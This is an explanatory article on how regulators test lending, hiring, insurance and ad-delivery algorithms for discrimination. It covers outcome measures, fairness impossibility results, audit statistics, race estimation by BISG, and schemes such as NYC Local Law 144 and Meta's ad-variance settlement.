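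A list of controls leaves the lender more freedom than a list of preapproved inputs, though the two look similar. A model that used only the controls would certainly pass. A model that also used rent payments could pass, as long as using them created little or no difference between similar borrowers. The regulator can also rerun the test with a different list to see how much the result depends on the choice of controls.

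When groups already differ in income and credit history, almost any accurate lending rule produces some gap between them, so it makes sense to compare a new rule with a baseline. In 2019 the CFPB reported on a test in which the online lender Upstart compared its machine-learning model with a hypothetical model that used traditional credit variables. Gillis warns that existing practice is a low standard in the long run and suggests raising the baseline over time.

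### One lender, several results

An outcome test's verdict can depend heavily on the measure it uses. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants have low debts and 400 have high debts. In group B, 400 have low debts and 600 have high debts. The lender approves 70 percent of applicants with low debts and 20 percent of those with high debts, whatever their group. In both groups, 88 percent of the low-debt applicants and 68 percent of the high-debt applicants would repay a loan. Among the applicants the lender approves, 95 percent repay.

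| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 50% | 40% | Ratio of 0.80 |
| Approved, among applicants with low debts | 70% | 70% | No gap |
| Approved, among applicants with high debts | 20% | 20% | No gap |
| Repaid, among approved applicants | 95% | 95% | No gap |
| Rejected, among applicants who would repay | 41% | 50% | 9 points |
| Approved, among applicants who would default | 12.5% | 8.3% | 4 points |

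The selection-rate ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher one, is exactly 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule, and one more rejection in group B would put it below. The ratio also depends on whether the regulator counts approvals or rejections. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 92 percent of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.94, well above the minimum, but the lender rejects the second group four times as often.

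If the regulator controls for debt, the gap falls to zero. A regulator who believes that group B has higher debts because of past discrimination might refuse to control for debt, and then the whole 10-point gap remains.

A test of error rates compares people who would turn out the same way. The lender turns away half of the reliable borrowers in group B but 41 percent of those in group A, because more of the reliable borrowers in group B have high debts. The lender treats applicants with the same debts identically, so a regulator who looked only at the gap after controls would miss this difference in error rates.

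The least discriminatory model that would serve the lender equally well is a more demanding baseline than existing practice. Suppose rent records help this lender find reliable borrowers among applicants with high debts. It could then approve 60 percent of low-debt applicants and 30 percent of high-debt ones. It would still make 900 loans, but the two groups' approval rates would be 48 and 42 percent, and the ratio would rise to 0.875. If borrowers repaid as often as before, the lender would have trouble justifying the old model. In a disparate-impact case, a plaintiff can win by pointing to an alternative like this.

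To find a model with a smaller gap in outcomes between groups, a developer usually has to train many models and run an outcome test on each. In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) note that courts use such tests to judge whether a practice has already caused a disadvantage, while developers treat them as a goal to optimize. The smallest gap found in a search is partly due to luck. If 20 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 400 people per group, the smallest measured gap will typically be about 3.5 points. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen model again on people whose data played no part in the search.

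### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The invented lender's approvals are equally reliable in both groups, but its error rates differ. A public dispute about this pattern began in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of defendants labeled high-risk reoffended in each.

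Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. For any group,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. PPV is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders without the label, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders with it. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

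In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in both groups 65 percent of people with a high-risk label reoffend and the tool misses 30 percent of reoffenders. The tool would then give the high-risk label to 39 percent of the Black defendants who do not reoffend and 24 percent of the white defendants who do not. Under Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing, if the label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of about 1.8 months more than their white counterparts.

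Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required calibration within each group, so that 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also required the two groups to have the same average score among reoffenders, and the same average score among non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

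A short calculation shows why. Let the average score be *s*₁ for reoffenders and *s*₀ for everyone else, in both groups. A group's average score is then *p s*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀, and calibration makes that average equal to *p*. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ = (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

If the base rates differ, *s*₁ − *s*₀ must be 1, which means that every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

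*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the conflict to a third common requirement, that scores have the same distribution in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three requirements. The paper also proves that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria never certifies fairness. Each criterion compares one average between the groups, and groups that match on every listed average can still differ on another. This only partly undermines outcome testing, because the theorem counts every difference in the groups' data as a possible violation, and a regulator who cares about a particular outcome, such as loan prices, can still measure it.

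Researchers have found some ways around the conflict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) separates the score from the decision based on it. Using COMPAS, it shows that scores can remain calibrated while the risk classifications have equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people change their behavior in response to the rule, equal error rates and equal PPV can both hold.

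A regulator can also accept approximate equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real-world datasets, which found that many models come close to satisfying measures that conflict in theory. How close a model can get depends partly on the base rates. In the sentencing example, base rates of 41 and 39 percent would give false positive rates of 26 and 24 percent, a gap that many regulators would tolerate. The actual base rates gave a gap of 15 points.

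### How many cases does a verdict need?

Even when everyone agrees on the measure, the regulator has only a sample. Suppose the sample shows approval rates of 50 percent for one group and 40 percent for another. With 100 people per group, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so the gap divided by its standard error, *z*, is about 1.4, below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. With 400 people per group, *z* is about 2.9. The selection-rate ratio is 0.8 in both samples, but only the larger one is good evidence of a real difference.

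Under the official text of the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. A ratio above four-fifths may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Practical significance matters in huge samples because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, as it was for the muscle-mass cut-off with 2 million guards.

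*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance, not whether it differs from zero. A normal approximation illustrates the idea. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the sample again shows 50 and 40 percent. With 100 people per group, the auditor can't show at 95 percent confidence that any gap exists. With 400, she can show that the gap is at least 4.2 points, but not that it exceeds the tolerance. With 1,600, the lower limit is 7.1 points, so she can certify a violation.

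The right standard of proof depends on what the auditor will do with the result. A formal finding can harm a lender, so Tang and colleagues limit the chance of a false accusation. They offer more sensitive tests for early screening, where missing a problem may do more harm than an unnecessary warning, but these tests raise more false alarms near the tolerance. They also add a correction for repeated testing when an audit covers many subgroups at once.

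Failing to prove a violation also doesn't prove compliance. If a sample of 400 people per group showed identical approval rates of 50 percent, the true gap could still be as large as 5.8 points at the same level of confidence. A lender that had to prove its gap was under 5 points would therefore fail, even though the sample showed no gap.

Testing for rare harms takes far more trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could pass 30,000 trials without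 a failure and still fail 1,000 times a day.

In general, random testing needs on the order of (1/*ε*) log(1/*δ*) cases to have a probability of 1 − *δ* of catching a problem that affects a share *ε* of cases (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022). In their paper, *XAudit*, an auditor submits pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and checks whether the prediction changes. With more information about the model, she can use far fewer queries. If the model is linear and its owner also reports the closest input that would reverse the prediction, one query is enough, because the direction of the change from the original input to that one shows whether the feature has any weight. This depends on the owner answering truthfully.

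The 3/*n* rule also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. Three thousand prompts that reword the same 30 questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ones.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

No real lender would have the information needed to calculate the invented lender's error rates. The finding that it rejected 50 percent of the reliable borrowers in group B depends on knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender's records contain outcomes only for the 400 people it approved, of whom 380 repaid. Based on those records, the share of reliable borrowers it turned away could be anywhere from zero, if all 600 rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 61 percent, if all of them would have repaid.

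Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects the COMPAS data, which Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms*, points out exclude defendants who remained in detention, although courts are supposed to use the tool for them too. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the model would reject, but this costs money in lending and may be unacceptable in criminal justice. Another uses differences between human decision-makers. If a lenient loan officer and a strict one see similar applicants, the lenient officer's records show what happened to some of the people the strict officer would have rejected. Comparisons of prices or approval rates avoid the problem because the model produces a price or decision for everyone.

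A test can also give the wrong answer because the population has changed. Suppose the invented lender opens a branch in a town where 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have low debts. With the same rule, it now approves 60 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B, and the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.58. Similarly, in the simulated Boston mortgage data, one random forest predicted quite different risks for the racial groups in urban Suffolk County but similar risks in more rural areas. A regulator who wants to compare lenders should therefore test them all on the same population, and one who wants to protect a particular community should test them on people from that community.

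A biased target is harder to detect, since the auditor may use the same target to count errors. The health algorithm that predicted the cost of care was about equally accurate for Black and white patients when accuracy was measured against cost. The COMPAS studies have a similar weakness because they count arrests, not crimes. If the police detect more of one group's offenses, some of the apparent difference in base rates comes from policing, and error rates measured against arrests will be wrong even in a larger sample.

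The company under audit can also influence the result. Suppose a lender's true gap is 10 points. A random sample of 100 people per group has about a 24 percent chance of showing a gap below 5. If the lender draws five samples and reports only the one with the smallest gap, that chance rises to 74 percent. The lender can also choose a favorable measure. For example, it could truthfully report that approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups, but leave out the reliable borrowers it rejected. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the measure and the sample before seeing any results.

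A dishonest company might also pass the test and then deploy a different model. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, propose that the regulator keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified model. If a customer challenges a decision, the regulator can use the fingerprint to check whether the certified model gives the same answer, without seeing the model. This catches the company only if someone challenges a decision on which the two models differ.

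### Guessing which group people belong to

All the comparisons so far require the auditor to know each person's group, but for many kinds of US lending, nobody has recorded it. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address using census figures.

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white. The applicant lives in a neighborhood where 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, so BISG assigns a probability of 67 percent. The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surname and neighborhood are unrelated.

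BISG works better for groups with distinctive surnames, such as Hispanic and Asian Americans, than for Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans. It also tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white neighborhoods, and they may have higher incomes than other Black applicants.

Even accurate probabilities can distort the measured gap. Suppose all of a lender's applicants are either Black or white. Half have an 80 percent probability of being Black, and the other half have a 20 percent probability. An auditor can count each applicant as Black if the probability is above 50 percent, or count each applicant partly in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities.

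| What drives approvals | True gap | Gap if each person counts in one group | Gap if each person counts in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: the lender approves 40% of Black and 50% of white applicants | 10 points | 6 points | 3.6 points |
| Neighborhood: it approves 40% of applicants in the first half and 50% in the second | 6 points | 10 points | 6 points |

If the lender discriminates by race itself, the auditor will understate the gap whether she counts each person in one group or divides each person proportionally among groups. If the lender discriminates by neighborhood, the first method overstates the gap and the second measures it correctly. The auditor usually doesn't know which kind of discrimination she is dealing with, so she can't tell how to correct the figure.

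BISG also reconstructs race from proxies, which is what input rules are meant to prevent. The auditor can use surnames and addresses to check a lender's decisions only because they carry information about race, and that same information lets the lender use them as proxies.

The regulator can avoid guessing in two ways. It can run the pricing rule on its own dataset, which already includes everyone's race, so the lender never has to collect it. Or it can use a method proposed by Kilbertus and colleagues, in which customers supply a sensitive attribute such as race in encrypted form. Each customer splits the answer into two numbers that look random, and gives one to the company and the other to the regulator. Neither can read the answer alone, but together they can calculate whether the model meets a fairness rule. Customers have to be willing to answer, and the method keeps their answers private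 only if the company and the regulator don't collude.

### Does the model predict what it is supposed to?

The measures so far compare how a model treats different groups. Coston instead starts by asking whether the model predicts its intended outcome better than an impermissible one, such as race. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. A questionnaire for depression lacks it if the answers measure anxiety just as well.

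Her test has three steps:

1. For each outcome, she uses separate data to convert the model's score into a probability of that outcome.
2. She calculates how far these probabilities are from the truth for each person.
3. She tests whether the errors for the intended outcome are smaller than those for the impermissible one by more than chance would explain.

A model passes if the test shows that its intended outcome has the smaller errors. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

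Coston trained a model on law school admission data to predict from test scores and college grades whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. She compared race and gender with three legitimate outcomes: first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which had the largest error of the outcomes for 46 percent of applicants, but failed for race, which had the smallest error for 91 percent.

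She also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the intended outcome. COMPAS failed when the impermissible outcome was being under 25, so the test did not show that the score measures more than youth. For race, the result was borderline, with a *p*-value of 0.0255, just above the corrected threshold of 0.025.

The test has a serious weakness when some outcomes are more common than others. About 94 percent of the applicants in the law school data are white, so giving every applicant a 94 percent chance of being white produces an average error of only about 0.23 on the scale Coston uses. Giving every applicant a 50 percent chance of above-median grades produces an error of 0.69. Race can therefore have a much lower error than grades even if the model contains no information about race, and converting the scores into probabilities doesn't fix this.

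Family income shows the effect. The model's score barely predicts whether an applicant comes from the highest income category (an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for overall grades). But only 8 percent of applicants are in that category, so the errors for income are small, and the model fails the test. The age result for COMPAS may have the same cause, since fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested. COMPAS's AUCs for the two outcomes were almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.70.

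Even with this objection, the law school model still raises a concern about race. The AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and it was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, which the model was trained to predict. The data are missing some applicants, particularly non-white ones, so the exact figures may be off. A fairer version of the test would first subtract the error of a constant guess from the error in predicting each outcome, as the measure of usable information does. Coston recommends that developers who fail her test reconsider the target and the data before they adjust the model. A failure would be a much better reason to reconsider them if the test included this correction.

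## Which method do regulators use, and what has it found?

Regulators use both methods, but most of their rules have produced little evidence about how models behave. US credit law mainly restricts inputs, and the EU's AI Act regulates the data behind high-risk systems. New York City makes employers publish outcome tests of hiring software. A 2022 settlement with Meta set numerical limits on how unevenly Facebook could deliver housing ads, and it has produced the most detailed record of results.

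| Scheme | What the company must show | Who checks | Source of data on protected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | It did not consider race, sex or other listed attributes | Federal agencies and courts | Lenders usually may not ask, except for mortgages |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Its data are relevant, representative and examined for bias | Usually the developer, whose records authorities can inspect | Sensitive data, under strict conditions |
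| New York City Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race, with no minimum | An independent auditor, then the public | Applicants' own answers |
| Colorado insurance law | Its outside data and models do not discriminate unfairly | The state insurance division | Race estimated from names and addresses, in a 2023 draft |
| Meta settlement | Most housing ads reach a mix of people close to the eligible audience | An outside reviewer, the Justice Department and a court | Users' stated sex, and race estimated from surname and zip code |

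### Rules about inputs and data

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). But a statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided that age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over.

The regulation also generally stops lenders from asking about these attributes. One exception lets a lender ask in order to test itself. Another requires lenders to ask mortgage applicants, so that regulators can monitor the results. An outcome test is therefore much easier to run on mortgages than on credit cards or car loans.

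When a dispute arises, a regulator may still have to look at outcomes. After the complaint about the Goldman Sachs credit card, the New York State Department of Financial Services examined underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination, and said that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. This was much better evidence than the bank's assurance that its algorithm was not given applicants' gender. But the finding depended on which characteristics the department accepted as legitimate reasons for different results, and spouses who share their finances can have very different credit records.

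The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) came close to making an input certificate a full legal defense. Under its 2019 draft, a lender accused of disparate impact could defend itself by listing the main inputs to its model, showing that none was a close proxy for a protected attribute, and showing that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. The lender could also defend itself by showing either that it was using a recognized third party's industry-standard model as intended or that a neutral expert had validated the model and its inputs.

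In the earlier file with 100 weak clues, the lender could probably have used the input defense because no single input was a close proxy for group membership. Together, though, the inputs reproduced most of the gap between the groups, which checking each one separately would miss. HUD's final rule in 2020 replaced the input defense with one that compared predicted outcomes for similar people. A federal court blocked that rule before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD restored its older disparate-impact rule.

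Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and life and health insurance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must record where the data came from and how they prepared it, and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The article sets no limit on differences in outcomes between groups.

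Unlike the US rule, Article 10 recognizes that a developer may need sensitive data to find a bias. It lets developers process special categories of data, such as ethnicity and health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Developers must restrict access to this data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data-protection rules cover them.

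The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organizations that deploy them. Either way, it is too early to judge whether Article 10 changes how systems treat people.

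### Outcome tests for hiring and insurance

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the overall median.

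The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law relies on disclosure, so it can only work if employers publish their results and somebody acts on them.

Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. The published ratios may also be unusually favorable, since an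 employer with a bad result has more reason to decide the law doesn't apply.

The state comptroller found the same difficulty in the city's enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), attributes part of the trouble to employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

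Colorado passed a law in 2021 regulating insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit records or purchasing habits, and of models built on those data. The first binding rule under the law requires insurers to have governance and risk management for these data and models. The rule has covered life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025.

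In September 2023 the state's insurance division also drafted a testing rule for life insurance that combines the two methods. Insurers would first estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then compare outcomes between racial groups. If approval rates differed by at least 5 percentage points, or premiums by at least 5 percent, and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to examine which outside data contributed to it. The result of an outcome test therefore determines when an insurer has to investigate its inputs. This would catch the combined effect of many weak proxies, but any errors in the race estimates would affect the result.

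### Meta's limits on unequal ad delivery

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the same day. The department said the lawsuit covered the targeting options Meta gave advertisers, the tools that found people similar to those on an advertiser's list, and the algorithms that chose which members of an audience saw an ad. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Researchers had already shown that this tool's audiences remained skewed after Facebook removed protected attributes. The settlement also required Meta to reduce disparities in who saw the ads.

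Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to do this. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, describe how it works:

1. Meta identifies the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Each group's share of all the ad views among these users is its eligible share.
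2. Once the ad is running, Meta calculates each group's share of the views of that ad.
3. It measures the distance between the two sets of shares, which the settlement calls the variance.
4. It raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together.

The variance is

½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

summed over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but men get 40 percent of the views and women 60 percent, the variance is 10 percent. That is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to restore the balance.

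The bids matter because ads compete in an automatic auction each time a user could see one. An ad's value in the auction is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. An ad targeted at everyone can still reach mostly women if the system predicts that women are more likely to respond to it. The VRS offsets this by multiplying the bid.

The part of the VRS that chooses between a higher and a lower bid receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment tends to reduce the variance. To correct a racial imbalance, it presumably relies on information in the summary that is related to race. So a system designed to equalize outcomes could pass the mildest input rule while depending on proxies.

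In January 2023 the parties agreed on targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a threshold. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers January to April 2024. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, is the outside reviewer that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted. An earlier Guidehouse report covers the preceding four months. For ads with at least 300 views, the results were:

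| Measure | Target coverage | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% |

Meta met every target, but only narrowly for race. The targets are also fairly loose, since nearly one ad in five could still have a racial variance above 10 percent. Some allowance is reasonable because results for ads with few views vary by chance. If delivery were neutral and each view were independent, an ad with an evenly split audience would exceed the 5 percent threshold for sex about 7 percent of the time with 300 views, but almost never with 1,000.

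Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it worked from totals that Meta had supplied. It could check the arithmetic and test Meta's methods on artificial data, but it could not independently confirm who had seen the ads. It also found that some samples of eligible users were too small until mid-January 2024, and that Meta had left out some ads tagged with more than one category. Guidehouse calculated that these and other omissions, even combined, could not have changed the verdict.

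The race figures also depend on BISG, which estimates race from surnames and addresses. Meta assigns a user to a group when the estimated probability passes 50 percent. Guidehouse found in its artificial data that a different cut-off could change the coverage, although it considered 50 percent reasonable.

The settlement put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. The department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last of them updated in December 2024.

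### What outside researchers found

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a $20 budget. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS, and left the other undeclared. None of the ads was actually for housing, because advertisers must declare real housing ads. The ads included one for a hair product that they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women, one for golf that they expected it to show mainly to white men, and others for colleges, insurance and financial products.

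The VRS reduced racial skew. The racial variance exceeded 10 percent without it in all 18 pairs that measured race, but fell below 10 percent with it in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The VRS had less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5 percent without it in 15 of the 18 pairs.

This test is partly circular. The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the VRS. Those ads will tend to look close to a baseline calculated from their own results. The experiment is good evidence that the VRS makes delivery more consistent between very different ads, but weaker evidence that it brings delivery to the right level.

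But ads with the VRS reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 percent. For the hair product, the researchers made six comparisons, three by race and three by sex. In four of them, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when the VRS was on. The samples are small, but they show how a disparity can shrink without anyone gaining access to an opportunity.

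The settlement allows this because it counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Half the views come from men and half from women, so the variance is zero if men and women also make up equal shares of the eligible audience.

Coverage also counts every ad above the minimum equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million. The researchers examined 32,867 political ads with 1.3 billion views and found that a platform that exempted the largest 19 percent of the ads would exempt 79 percent of the views. They present this as a possibility and don't claim that Meta did it. Guidehouse's figures are a little reassuring because coverage for race was slightly higher among ads with more than 1,000 views. That category still combines small campaigns with enormous ones, but Guidehouse has the view counts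 for each ad and could use them to check whether the largest ads were exempted.

Meta also chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, a plan it mentioned in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), but the effect there was much weaker. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, Black users made up 43 to 44 percent of its views. The share was 55 to 60 percent when they declared it as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65 percent without the VRS. They tested only one product this way, but the result suggests that the legally binding targets made a difference.

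The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. But it requires someone to sort users by race and sex before showing them an ad, and the settlement forbids Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on protected characteristics. The researchers suggest that Meta could divide the budget itself using estimated race, which would use race even more directly than the VRS does.

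### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Meta lawsuit alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Since April 2025, the federal government has been trying to abandon disparate impact as a legal theory. Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change.

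The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977. Under the new text, which took effect on July 21, 2026, a neutral criterion is a violation only if it is a proxy that a lender designed or applied with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics.

This matters for proxy reconstruction because it usually happens unintentionally. In the earlier loan example, deleting the protected attribute was enough to raise the weight on changing jobs. Under the CFPB's reading, a borrower harmed by that shift would have no claim under the Act unless she could show that someone intended it. The lender's proof that it had deleted the attribute would be strong evidence against her.

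The legal dispute is about whether the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, partly because that law refers to the consequences of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable phrase, which is the CFPB's best argument. Consumer Finance Monitor says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. NCLC replies, citing a Senate report from the time, that Congress modeled the Act on the approach in *Griggs*, and that it has amended the Act repeatedly over 50 years without rejecting the effects test.

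According to the executive order, liability for unequal results pushes businesses to consider race to avoid being sued. Opponents argue that without such liability, nobody has to correct an unnecessary barrier that arose by accident. The CFPB expects lower compliance costs, and lenders might pass some of the savings on to customers. But according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the bureau said it lacked the data to quantify these effects and acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

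The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell discrimination testing to lenders, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal whichever side wins.

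Other federal changes make outcomes harder to measure. In May 2026 the CFPB cut back the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, removing prices and the reasons for denials. Outsiders can still use the remaining data to compare approval rates, but not what approved businesses pay. In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, although a repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

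States can continue under their own laws. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong credit discrimination statutes. It also notes that New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that disparate impact may still be unlawful there. In May 2026, Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law.

Massachusetts has applied its law to a lending model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the state's attorney general. She alleged that Earnest's model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Race isn't part of that input, and a lender could plausibly defend it as a predictor of default, so a rule against only intentional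 discrimination would probably not prohibit its use.

### What should a regulator with limited access inspect?

Economists have studied which method to use by asking what a regulator can see and how far the company's interests differ from the public's. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues start with a public-spirited planner who builds the algorithm herself. She decides who gets something valuable, such as a loan, and wants good results but gives extra weight to a disadvantaged group.

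They find that the planner should train the model on any input that improves the prediction, including group membership, and express her concern for equity only in the decision rule. The earlier example of colleges that discriminate against minority applicants shows why. Minority borrowers who had not attended college had an 8.8 percent risk of default, but a race-blind model estimated it at about 10 percent. If the planner accepted risks up to 9 percent, she would wrongly reject these borrowers using the blind model. To lend to still more of them, she could accept a higher risk for that group, and an accurate prediction would let her calculate the cost.

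The paper then considers private firms, some of which may prefer one group for reasons unrelated to performance. A regulator who sees only a firm's decisions can't easily tell prejudice from the use of legitimate information. In that case, rules against disparate treatment and disparate impact are useful, as they are for human decision-makers. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can check each directly, and banning a predictive input only makes the model less accurate. The paper concludes that with this much disclosure, using algorithms would lead to less discrimination than leaving the decisions to people.

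This is a strong argument against relying on input bans, but it depends on unusually favorable conditions. The planner can set different cut-offs for different groups, which US law generally forbids lenders from doing by race. The regulator also gets the complete training procedure. In practice, Guidehouse received only totals from Meta, and New York City often did not know that an employer was using a tool.

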